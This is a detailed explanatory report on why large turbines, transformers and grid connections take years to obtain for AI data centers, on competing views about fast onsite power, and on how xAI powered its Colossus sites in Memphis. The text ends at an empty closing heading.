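# Fast routes to electric power that avoid the turbine and transformer backlogs

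## Why large power equipment takes years to get

A large data center can draw as much electricity as a city. Its owner normally connects it to the public grid or builds a power station for it, and both require machines that manufacturers make in small numbers and sell years in advance. Some AI companies have avoided parts of this usual route and switched on hundreds of megawatts within months by using smaller generators, batteries, or sites that already had a grid connection.

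The delay matters for AI because power equipment is often named as a limit on how fast AI companies, or an AI system directing physical work, could expand. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who said access to power is among the top five bottlenecks for US data centers, and probably ranks first.

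### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity. A kettle draws 1.5 to 3 kilowatts (kW) while it boils. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW, and a high-speed train at full speed draws roughly 10 MW. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, or enough for 750,000 US homes by Osmonbekov's figure.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day. *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centers used about 415 million MWh in 2024. That is an average of about 47 GW. A data center needs power at nearly every hour, so a generator with a high yearly output may still be of little use to it.

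Engineers rate generators by nameplate capacity and firm capacity. Nameplate capacity is the most a generator can produce under rated conditions. Firm capacity is the output its owner can count on at nearly any hour, after allowing for failures and maintenance. Twelve 10 MW engines have a nameplate capacity of 120 MW, but an owner who allows for one being under repair while another breaks down can count on only 100 MW. The gap is much wider for solar panels, which produce nothing at night, and a battery runs empty after a few hours.

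Grid planners measure a new plant's firm capacity by estimating how much extra demand it would let the whole system serve without more outages. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect the US grid to gain barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, even though solar and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity. They forecast 21 GW of new US data centers in 2026 alone.

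### From the power plant to the customer

In a gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a chamber where burning gas heats it. The hot gas then spins rows of blades that turn a shaft, which drives a generator. Utilities build their big plants around heavy-duty turbines, which produce hundreds of megawatts each and, according to Bigica, more than 600 MW in the largest classes. A combined-cycle plant adds a boiler that uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the same gas but needs more equipment and takes longer to build.

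Generators produce electricity at roughly 10,000 to 25,000 volts, which is too low to send large amounts of power long distances. A higher voltage carries the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. A generator step-up transformer therefore raises the voltage, often to several hundred thousand volts, before the power enters a transmission line.

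A transformer consists mainly of copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil repeatedly reverses the core's magnetism, which drives a current in the other coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages.

Transmission lines meet at substations, fenced yards of transformers, switches and circuit breakers where operators change the voltage and route power from one line to another. The breakers cut the current within a fraction of a second when something goes wrong, such as a tree touching a line. A very large data center usually has its own substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. Smaller transformers near the computer halls lower it to a few hundred.

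Every unit of electricity passes through several transformers on its way to a user, as Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University points out in Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026). Without transformers, he adds, a company can finish a data center or a power plant and be unable to connect it to the grid.

### Current waits

**Heavy-duty turbines.** GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi hold about two thirds of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*. POWER Magazine's *Full Throttle* reports that GE Vernova's backlog, which includes firm orders and paid reservations for production slots, grew from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026 the backlog was 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine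 backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed 20 GW of new business in the quarter ending in June (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026).

GE Vernova aims to produce 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026 and 24 GW a year by 2028. At those rates, 116 GW would take between five and six years to build, which implies about the same delivery date.

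Siemens Energy has the shortest wait of the three, about three years as of August 2026. It had no free slots before its 2028 fiscal year, and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Mitsubishi Power says its lead time, from order to delivery, is five years or more, up from two years just after the pandemic. An executive said in June 2026 that the company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A buyer who orders in late 2026 can therefore expect a heavy-duty turbine around the end of 2029 at the earliest, and in 2031 or later from two of the three makers.

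These dates apply to buyers who join the back of the queue, but Siemens Energy says customers willingly pay a premium for earlier delivery. Others buy machines that someone else ordered. For example, Hallador Energy, a US power producer, acquired 460 MW of unused Siemens turbines in June 2026, according to Bigica. Smaller machines, such as jet-engine turbines and piston engines, also have queues, but these are often shorter.

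**Combined-cycle plants** are slow to build because they need a steam boiler, a steam turbine and a good deal of skilled labor as well as a gas turbine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the time from planning to operation at four to six years in some US grid regions. Gas plants in general used to take about 24 months and now take at least four years, even on optimistic assumptions. Their average cost rose 66% in two years to $2,157 per kW in 2025, or about $2.2 billion for a 1 GW plant, according to BloombergNEF figures cited by Bigica.

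Waits for large transformers now run from a little over two years to about four. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, shows the average wait rising from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. POWER Magazine reported that the consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units.

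Reports from 2026 show that waits have not shortened. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at the consulting and accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave three to four years for step-up transformers, against a historical norm of about 18 months. In November, Tuddenham (2026) wrote in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that lead times had risen over four years from about six months to more than two years. The sources disagree about how long the wait was originally, and the lowest current figure covers transformers in general, while the highest ones are for the biggest units. A gigawatt site needs the biggest units, so three years is a safer planning figure than two.

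Rising demand explains much of the increase in lead times. US demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers rose 116%. Manufacturers cannot just speed up production of a standard model, because they design each large transformer for its project and test it individually, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. The cores also need a special magnetic steel that only one US mill produces. Lead times for the small transformers that serve local networks peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 but have since eased, which gives designers a reason to avoid large units where they can.

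Dvorkin and his colleague Boyu Yao modeled the next four years and found that the United States would fall almost 15% short of the transformers it needs if demand stays high. A trade disruption would widen the gap to about 25%. If demand grows modestly, there would be enough transformers, but other grid equipment would still run about 16% short. The forecast depends heavily on how many planned data centers companies build, because data centers could account for up to two thirds of the equipment shortfall.

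High-voltage breakers and large transformers both delay grid connections, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They describe utilities that agree to supply, for example, 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment is not available. Switchgear, the enclosed assemblies of breakers and switches that distribute power within a site, arrives sooner, with an average lead time of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

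**Grid connections.** Before a utility connects a large customer, it studies whether the existing lines and power plants can carry the load, and it may then have to build new ones. In northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, the utility Dominion Energy told developers in 2024 that the largest projects could wait up to seven years. New power plants also wait to connect. Those that began commercial operation in the United States in 2025 had requested a connection a median of five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that Osmonbekov cites. Data center developers typically ask for power within one to two years, and Burke expects 50 to 60% of their projects not to get it in that time.

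Equipment is slow to arrive partly because US electricity demand hardly grew for about 25 years and the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", as Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov. Generation is also running short. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the spare firm capacity on the US grid, after peak demand and required reserves, is close to zero and turns negative by 2027. A utility with good wires to a site may therefore still have no power to supply it.

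| Item | What the wait covers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | Order to delivery | About 3 years (Siemens Energy); about 5 years or more (GE Vernova, Mitsubishi) | Jaffe, August 2026; S&P Global, July 2026 |
| Combined-cycle plant | Planning to operation | 4 to 6 years in some regions | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Large power transformer | Order to delivery | Over 2 years, up to 4 for the biggest | Tuddenham, November 2026; pv magazine, May 2026 |
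| Switchgear | Order to delivery | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Grid connection for a power plant | Request to commercial operation | Median of 5 years | Osmonbekov, for US plants completed in 2025 |
| Grid connection for a large data center in northern Virginia | Request to full service | Up to 7 years | Dominion Energy, 2024 |

### Why makers expanded slowly, and what they are adding

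Manufacturers make few heavy-duty turbines. GE Vernova has been making about 50 a year and is spending to reach 70 to 80 by the end of 2026, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment*. New capacity is expensive and takes many years of orders to pay off, and the industry has misjudged demand before. BloombergNEF says earlier booms ended in plant closures and bankruptcies, and warns that softer AI demand or cheaper batteries could end this one the same way.

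All three large turbine makers are expanding, mostly inside existing plants. GE Vernova may go beyond its 24 GW target and reach 30 GW a year in 2030 if orders hold up. Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines in 2026 and is adding capacity for medium-sized machines. Mitsubishi intends to double its 2024 output. Among smaller makers, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is more than doubling its capacity because of US orders, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). BloombergNEF expects announced expansions to raise world output by more than half, to 102 GW a year by 2030.

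Turbine makers' expansion is probably too small to shorten the queue. Siemens Energy forecasts world demand of 110 to 120 GW a year, and Mitsubishi Power puts current demand above 100 GW, though both companies make turbines and have an interest in high estimates. GE Vernova's Ihab Chaaban told Bigica that the company's expansion would go to filling existing orders and would not shorten lead times soon. Extra assembly halls also help only if the parts arrive. Turbine blades must survive extreme heat, so foundries cast the most exposed ones as single crystals of metal. BloombergNEF lists these blades, large forgings, special alloys and skilled workers among the constraints that now limit delivery.

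Transformer makers are adding capacity too, in the United States, Mexico and South Korea, but Wood Mackenzie found that prices were still high in 2025 because of the shortage.

### The machine, the connection and permission

A site that faces "a five-year wait for power" may be waiting for different things. A factory may not yet have delivered a turbine or transformer. The developer may have every machine on site but still need the utility to finish its studies and lines. Or a public authority may not yet have given permission to build or run the plant, usually in the form of an air pollution permit or local land-use approval. A developer can shorten the wait for a machine by buying an earlier place in the queue. Spending more does less to speed up a connection that depends on a new transmission line, and a permit has its own legal steps.

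PJM runs the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of proposed power plants there have cleared the connection studies and received or signed an agreement. But since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW have collapsed after signing, largely because of permit denials, supply-chain delays and failed financing, so a faster connection queue would have saved few of them. Permitting accounted for 29% of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%.

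A developer can wait for equipment, permits and a grid connection at the same time. If a turbine takes four years, a permit one and a connection five, starting all three at once takes five years instead of ten. To save this time, some owners now order turbines, boilers and transformers before they have secured their permits, as *Full Throttle* describes. They accept the risk that they may not be allowed to run the equipment.

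The wait for a utility connection often includes the wait for a transformer that the utility itself has ordered. A site that generates all its own electricity avoids the utility's queue, but its owner still has to find generators and get permission to run them.

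## Four views on how fast power can be had

Energy analysts, developers and investors disagree about how quickly a company can get generators and start running them. Most hold one of four views, and a few hold two. Much of the argument concerns power "behind the meter", which a customer generates on its own side of the utility's meter. A site with such generators may also have a grid connection, unlike an off-grid site, which has no working connection.

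### Money and small machines

SemiAnalysis argues that a rich buyer can get power quickly by using dozens or hundreds of smaller machines instead of the huge turbines that utilities queue for, because many more factories make the smaller machines. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 22 manufacturers that had won off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. They also tracked 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. AI companies face less competition for piston engines than for turbines because utilities are less interested in them.

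Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, observed that when buyers are in a hurry, the supplier with free production slots and a credible delivery date tends to win the order, almost regardless of the machine's other merits. For example, a plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio combines three models of turbine with a set of piston engines. The main example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which built a 100,000-chip data center in Memphis in four months and powered it with truck-mounted turbines and engines.

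The investment bank Jefferies also thinks the machines are available. Its analysts wrote that generation equipment is "increasingly not the primary bottleneck". Latitude Media reported in February 2026 that they expect the world's yearly supply of gas turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80% by 2030, to over 125 GW. About 46 GW of that would come from makers of behind-the-meter equipment, up from roughly 21 GW in 2025. Jefferies expects buyers to reserve over 90% of large-turbine output for 2028, but only about 65% of behind-the-meter output. For 2029, the figures are 70% and 33%.

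The forecast predates the 20 GW of orders that SemiAnalysis counted in the second quarter, so some of the free slots have probably been taken. It also covers deliveries two or more years away. A company that wants power within six months has to rent machines or buy them from someone who already has them.

### What a megawatt earns

Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power the computers themselves use). Whether that is expensive depends on how much revenue the computers generate, and SemiAnalysis has published two figures for this that differ about tenfold. Pandey and colleagues gave $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt per year in December 2025, and Holbrook and colleagues gave $100 billion in September 2026.

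The lower figure is a cloud company's revenue from renting out its computers. The higher figure is the revenue an AI developer such as Anthropic can earn by running its own models on those computers and charging customers for the output. The developer pays the rent out of that revenue, so adding the two figures would count the rent twice.

| | Renting out computers | Selling a model's output |
|---|---|---|
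| Revenue per GW per year | $10–12 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue per MW per year | $10–12 million | $100 million |
| Revenue from six extra months at 400 MW | $2–2.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Time for revenue to equal the plant's cost | 5–6 months | 18 days |

Holbrook and colleagues say 20 days, which is the result after applying their gross margin of 90%.

The $100 billion figure is closer to a maximum than an average. It applies to computers that serve paying customers, but developers also use many of their computers to train new models, which earns nothing directly. It also assumes that customers keep buying at today's prices. At that rate, the 21 GW of new US data centers that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 would earn $2.1 trillion a year, far more than the AI industry earns.

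The lower figure is enough to support the argument for speed. A 400 MW site that opens six months early takes in $2 to 2.4 billion from rentals in that time, while its power plant costs about $2 billion. The extra fuel used by a less efficient plant adds little by comparison. Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026) uses a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units. At that price, an efficient 1 GW plant running all year burns roughly $250 million of gas, and a plant that is 30% less efficient burns about $350 million. The extra $100 million is around 1% of a 1 GW site's annual rental revenue.

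The profit from starting earlier can be much smaller than the revenue, however. Jigar Shah, a clean-energy investor who used to run the US Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, told Roberts (2026), in *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, that a 1,000 MW data center can cost up to $50 billion and earns about $12 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $10 billion a year, most of a cloud company's revenue. A company that has already bought its chips bears that cost even while they have no power, so starting earlier is worth nearly the full revenue. A company that can postpone buying chips loses only the profit during a delay. Speed is therefore worth most to owners of idle chips and to developers that sell their own models.

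Shah agrees that companies dealing in such sums will not worry about a $200 million problem, but he doubts money can make the plants work.

### From an order to a running plant

Skeptics of fast onsite power accept that AI companies will pay for it, but they argue that a company can buy a generator and still wait years for a permit, a gas supply, skilled workers or a loan.

Enverus, an energy data company, takes the most moderate view. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports the company's estimate that piston engines, fuel cells and small or medium turbines typically reach commercial operation in 18 to 24 months, while a large combined-cycle plant can take up to 80. Enverus expects behind-the-meter plants to serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36% of the total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis projected more than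 40 GW by 2028. Both firms expect small machines to supply much of the power, but Enverus expects capacity to grow far more slowly.

Wood Mackenzie is more pessimistic. Its analysts argue that AI computers change their power use so abruptly that they can damage engines and turbines, and that each site needs its own engineering solution. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is rewriting its requirements for how data centers must behave during grid disturbances, and the analysts think sites in late-stage development are unlikely to comply without new equipment. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel, quoted in Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid*, expects many failures and says "it's not a model that will scale".

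Tim Hade goes further, calling any off-grid data center project "a science experiment" in Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. He used to develop microgrids, small power systems that can run separately from the main grid, and now works at Voltus, which pays businesses to adjust their electricity use. He thinks an off-grid project takes 36 to 48 months at best, partly because some electrical parts have lead times of 200 weeks. He attributes about 80% of the difficulty to the electrical equipment between the generators and the computers, which he says few people know how to design. He knew of only one off-grid site above 500 MW that had been built, xAI's, and it has since connected to the grid.

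Holbrook and colleagues reply that behind-the-meter plants will power about 3 GW of US computing by the end of 2026, which is too much to dismiss as an experiment. But that total includes sites with a grid connection, so it does not refute Hade's point about large off-grid sites. A better test is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which has 1.4 GW of planned IT power and more than 500 engines, and was about to start operating in September 2026.

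The two sides look further apart than they are because people use "off-grid" and "behind the meter" loosely. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, July 2026) reports that the research firm Cleanview counted about 90 GW of data centers that plan to generate some of their own power, while the risk analysis firm Occam Edge counted 10.6 GW at sites where onsite generation would be the main supply. Hade's estimate of perhaps 10 GW at best is for off-grid data centers, a narrower category than the one SemiAnalysis's 40 GW covers.

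**Finance** stops some projects before construction. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want the developer to have a long-term contract with a reliable customer, the customer first wants a credible timetable, and the developer can't offer a timetable until it has money for equipment deposits. Shah says major investors refuse to finance off-grid data centers because their engineers have not confirmed that the plants will work. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, compares these projects to the fiber-optic cable left unused after the dot-com bust and calls them "Dark Gigawatts". A company that can pay $5 billion from its own funds avoids most of this problem, and SemiAnalysis thinks xAI probably did so.

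**Skilled labor** is harder to buy, and all sides of the argument agree it is short. Jefferies called the shortage a "persistent, inflexible problem", and Energy Central's *NextEra contracted 4 GW of new generation projects in Q1* reports that the power company NextEra has enough turbines for its gas plants but too few workers. SemiAnalysis expects the data center industry to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, of whom the United States has only about 10,200, and piston engines need electricians, whom the data center also needs. Fuel cells need few of the scarce trades. Assembling electrical rooms in a factory cuts licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85%, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

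Many of the skeptics' objections are about how much the whole industry can build, and they apply less to one exceptional buyer. Even Wood Mackenzie's analysts think that the most experienced and best-funded developers can overcome the obstacles, and that companies able to run reliably without guaranteed grid service will grow faster than their rivals. xAI could get power in months while most developers who copy it take years or fail.

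### Solar panels and batteries

John Ketchum, NextEra's chief executive, argued at an energy conference in March 2025 that renewables could be built faster than gas plants. S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2025) reports that he called renewables "ready to go right now" and said a company that set out to buy a gas turbine and build a plant around it would have to wait until 2030 or later. He added that a combined-cycle plant would cost $2,400 per kW, more than three times what it used to, and that builders had lost many of the contractors who once worked on gas plants.

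Average US development times support him. *Speed to Deploy*, from the solar industry's trade association, SEIA, puts them at 1.44 years for solar, 1.69 years for batteries, 2.58 years for a simple gas turbine plant and four years for a combined-cycle plant. But these averages are for ordinary power plants, and a rented turbine on a trailer avoids most of the steps that take up those 2.58 years.

Ketchum was talking mainly about plants that feed the grid. In a 2024 study, a team from the payments company Stripe, the software firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids argued for off-grid solar microgrids that combine panels, batteries and backup gas generators. In North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, they say a well-planned project could go from concept to operation in 12 to 18 months if approvals are simple and the work proceeds in parallel.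 They estimate that the US Southwest has room for more than 1,200 GW of data centers powered this way, several times what they expect AI to need by 2030. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built one at large scale.

The case for solar is strongest when a buyer needs many gigawatts. Factories already mass-produce panels and batteries, while turbine makers depend on a few foundries for their blades. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), by an engineer who led the development of two supercomputer lines, compares this to the 1980s, when computer designers began to build large machines out of cheap mass-market chips. Shah similarly says that manufacturers can supply batteries in abundance while gas equipment is scarce.

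Solar needs a great deal of land. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers* (2026) reports that when Meta planned a gas plant with 813 small generators in El Paso, the local utility told regulators that solar and batteries would need thousands of acres next to the site, which were not available. The Jefferies note also weakens Ketchum's argument about timing. His date of 2030 applies to a buyer at the back of the queue for a large turbine, but if smaller gas machines are available by 2028, or for rent now, solar loses much of its speed advantage.

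Ketchum has kept to his position while hedging it. In April 2026 he told analysts that gas was needed but "not quick", while solar and storage were quick (Storrow, 2026, *NextEra sees boom in renewable orders as it plans gas build-out*). NextEra had just recorded its best quarter for renewable orders, but it was also advancing plans for two of the largest gas plants in the country.

### Connections that already exist

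Some companies avoid as much construction as they can by looking for sites that are already connected to the grid. Bitcoin mines have grid connections and transformers that can serve a data center, and old power plants have the lines that once carried their output. The grid itself also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the few hours when demand peaks. Shah says US grids now run at less than 50% of their capacity on average, down from about 70%.

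A data center could agree to draw nothing from the grid during the 300 hours of the year when the grid has the least spare capacity, and run on batteries or its own generators instead. It could then use the grid's spare capacity for the other 8,460 hours, or about 97% of the year. Shah thinks covering those 300 hours is the best use for the gas generators that AI companies have already bought.

Hade considers this the only approach that can work at large scale in the next three to five years, because it depends more on software and market rules than on new machines. He cites an estimate by Amit Narayan, founder of the software company GridCare, that the US grid has 300 GW of spare capacity. The near-zero figure from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues applies to customers that never reduce their demand, and Hade objects that the study left out flexible customers. A developer who wants uninterrupted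 grid power should use the lower figure, but one who can shut down or switch to generators may find much more capacity.

Some evidence suggests this can be quick. Shah told Roberts that GridCare had combined data that the Oregon utility Portland General held in separate systems, and had cut the time to connect a data center from four years to nine months. This is one case, described by an admirer, and the data center still needed a utility willing to cooperate.

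Wood Mackenzie's analysts doubt that many data centers will accept interruptions outside emergencies, since their contracts often allow less than an hour of downtime a year. A heat wave or winter storm would interrupt many sites at once, when diesel for backup generators was hardest to deliver. The grid runs short more often as more customers connect on these terms, so an early applicant may get a better deal than later ones.

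### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these people and companies sell something their view favors. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its tracker of onsite power orders, and Enverus and Wood Mackenzie also sell energy research. NextEra develops solar and battery projects as well as gas plants. Scale Microgrids builds the kind of system its staff helped study. Voltus earns money from flexible demand, and Shah advises clean-energy startups.

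Statements that run against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Brock Andrus's company, Joule, is developing an off-grid campus in Utah. According to Latitude Media, he agreed at a conference in April 2026 that such projects would probably be a small part of the market, and said his customers still wanted a grid connection eventually. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that no kind of onsite power avoids every obstacle.

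The four views give different answers to five practical questions:

1. **Machines.** How many generators can a buyer rent or take over from someone else now, and how many new ones can it get within two years?
2. **Permits and fuel.** Can a company legally run them as soon as they arrive, and can a pipeline deliver enough gas?
3. **Off-grid operation.** Can a private power plant keep up with the sudden swings of AI computers without breaking down, and how much spare equipment does that take?
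4. **Solar.** Can panels and batteries supply hundreds of megawatts around the clock before gas machines could, and on how much land?
5. **Existing connections.** How much capacity is really free at old industrial sites and on the grid, and how quickly can a new user take it over?

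## How xAI powered Colossus

Colossus is a group of AI data centers on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee. Supporters and critics of fast onsite power both cite it because xAI ran huge numbers of chips there on generators before the local utility could supply them. Mississippi's environmental regulator has published the arrival date of every temporary turbine at the main power site, which makes the plant's growth unusually easy to follow.

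Elon Musk's company xAI began the project in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026 and folded it into an AI division called SpaceXAI. In October 2026, Musk said he would rename the division SpaceXSI (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026), and its website now uses that name.

### Colossus 1

Musk has said that building a data center from scratch could have taken up to two years, so xAI looked for a vacant factory. It reportedly considered eight locations before choosing a former Electrolux appliance plant in South Memphis, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The plant is in an industrial park that already had heavy power infrastructure and is close to a 1.1 GW gas-fired power station.

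The building could draw only about 8 MW from the grid in July 2024. The substation serving it could deliver at most 50 MW, and xAI had asked for 150 MW.

Generators on trailers provided the rest of the power. VoltaGrid, which supplies truck-mounted gas engines, delivered the first ones in June 2024, and xAI switched on its first group of computers in September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. By then the site also had at least one 16 MW gas turbine, and a 16-inch gas main fed the generators.

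xAI took 122 days to build the first part of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips that ran largely on temporary generators. This often-quoted figure does not include the time the utility needed to deliver 150 MW. xAI also started with a finished building, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as "erected from scratch" in that time. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, also gives the figure of 122 days and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

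In January 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was still arranging to build a substation, at xAI's expense, for the first 150 MW of grid power, and was reviewing a request for 150 MW more. Its chief executive called the limit on supply "a physics problem, not a political problem", as Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus' supercomputer*. The first 150 MW had arrived by May 2025. Cleanview concluded from satellite images taken in May 2026 that a second substation was complete and that the site had 300 MW.

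The utility delivered the first 150 MW in about a year, whereas waits in northern Virginia can be as long as seven years. The generators let xAI start about eight months earlier than it could have on grid power alone.

While it waited, xAI kept adding turbines. In early 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15, but a few months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew over the site twice and counted 35. Their total capacity is uncertain because trailer-mounted turbines vary in size. As grid power arrived, xAI removed most of them. In May 2026 Cleanview found 12 left, with a total capacity of about 198 MW. Together with the grid supply, they gave Colossus 1 roughly 500 MW.

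### Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in the Whitehaven district of Memphis on March 7, 2025. By August 22 Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers beside it, enough to cool about 200 MW of computers. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took OpenAI and its partners 15. Their comparison is about cooling equipment, however, and the computers still needed electricity.

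The generators are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power plant site that xAI bought in mid-2025. New medium-voltage lines carry the power to the warehouse.

On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's regulator accepted that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed twelve months or less. The first three arrived on August 1, according to the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). By August 29, the site had 18 turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 405 MW.

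A turbine produces no power until workers connect it. *Colossus 2* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, follows the site through satellite images and describes several turbines as not fully connected on September 8. They looked connected by October 19, seven to eleven weeks after they arrived, and Epoch AI thinks the first computers at Colossus 2 were running by about then. However, Ontiveros and colleagues thought seven of the turbines were already running in mid-September.

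Ontiveros and colleagues thought those seven turbines were 35 MW machines, which would total 245 MW. The state's inventory lists no temporary turbines of that size, but it does list seven 16.5 MW turbines that arrived in the first three weeks of August. If these were the ones in the pictures, they could produce only about 115 MW together.

Nine more turbines arrived between November 30, 2025, and January 6, 2026. Epoch AI estimates IT power from cooling equipment, satellite and drone images, and company filings.

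| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Expected output (MW) | IT power, Epoch AI (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 18 | 405 | 364 | 239 |
| January 13, 2026 | 27 | 576 | 505 | 239 |
| April 6, 2026 | 37 | 876 | 805 | 490 |
| May 13, 2026 | 58 | 1,461 | 1,387 | – |
| June 15, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 | 1,432 | 946 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 | 1,702 | – |

Expected output is the company's estimate of what each turbine can produce at the site at 59 °F. It is lower than nameplate capacity for many of the turbines, which is why Cleanview put the fleet at 495 MW in late 2025 when the nameplate total for 27 turbines is 576 MW. Gas turbines produce less in hot weather, so the plant's limit is even lower on a summer afternoon in Memphis.

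**Counts of the turbines** differed in May 2026. The state reported 46, while Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from the middle of the month. Most of the difference comes from the dates of the counts. The inventory lists 45 turbines on May 1, 51 on May 2 and 58 by May 9, so the state's figure was probably right at the start of the month but soon out of date. The company didn't have to tell the state when it added a turbine, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026), and it sent updated lists only occasionally. The one extra turbine in Cleanview's count may be a miscount or one the company had not yet listed. The state's later counts of 60 in June and 69 in July agree with the inventory, and Scientific American's figure of about 1,775 MW matches the 1,776 MW total above.

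### Megawatts per month

From August 1, 2025, to July 15, 2026, the company brought in 1,776 MW, or about 155 MW a month. It added 1,216 MW of that in the first six and a half months of 2026, or about 190 MW a month.

Deliveries came in bursts. No turbines arrived between the end of August and November 30, or for eleven weeks after January 6. Then 31 turbines totaling 885 MW arrived between March 24 and May 9. A monthly average is a poor guide to what a buyer can get in a given month. The best weeks mainly reflect how fast trucks and crews can work once the turbines exist.

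These rates also leave out preparation time. Colossus 2 had 239 MW of working computers about seven and a half months after the warehouse purchase, 490 MW after 13 months and 946 MW after a little over 15 months. That averages about 62 MW of IT power a month, well under half the rate at which turbines arrived.

Part of that gap is unavoidable, because cooling, electrical losses and spare machines take a share of the capacity. In June 2026 the turbines' expected output was about 1.5 times the IT power. If cooling and losses added a quarter to the IT power, the site needed about 1,180 MW and had about 250 MW to spare, equal to the output of eight or nine of the larger turbines. Epoch AI used the turbines' capacity as one check on its June estimate of IT power, so the estimate is not fully independent of that capacity.

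Colossus 2 is strong evidence that off-grid sites can grow faster than the most pessimistic estimates. Tim Hade estimated that such a project would take at least 36 to 48 months. He treated xAI as an exception that had since connected to the grid, but only Colossus 1 had done so. Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026, and xAI told a court that month that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The site also took less than the 18 to 24 months that Enverus considers typical for small machines, which suggests that its methods matter more than the type of generator.

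### What made the speed possible

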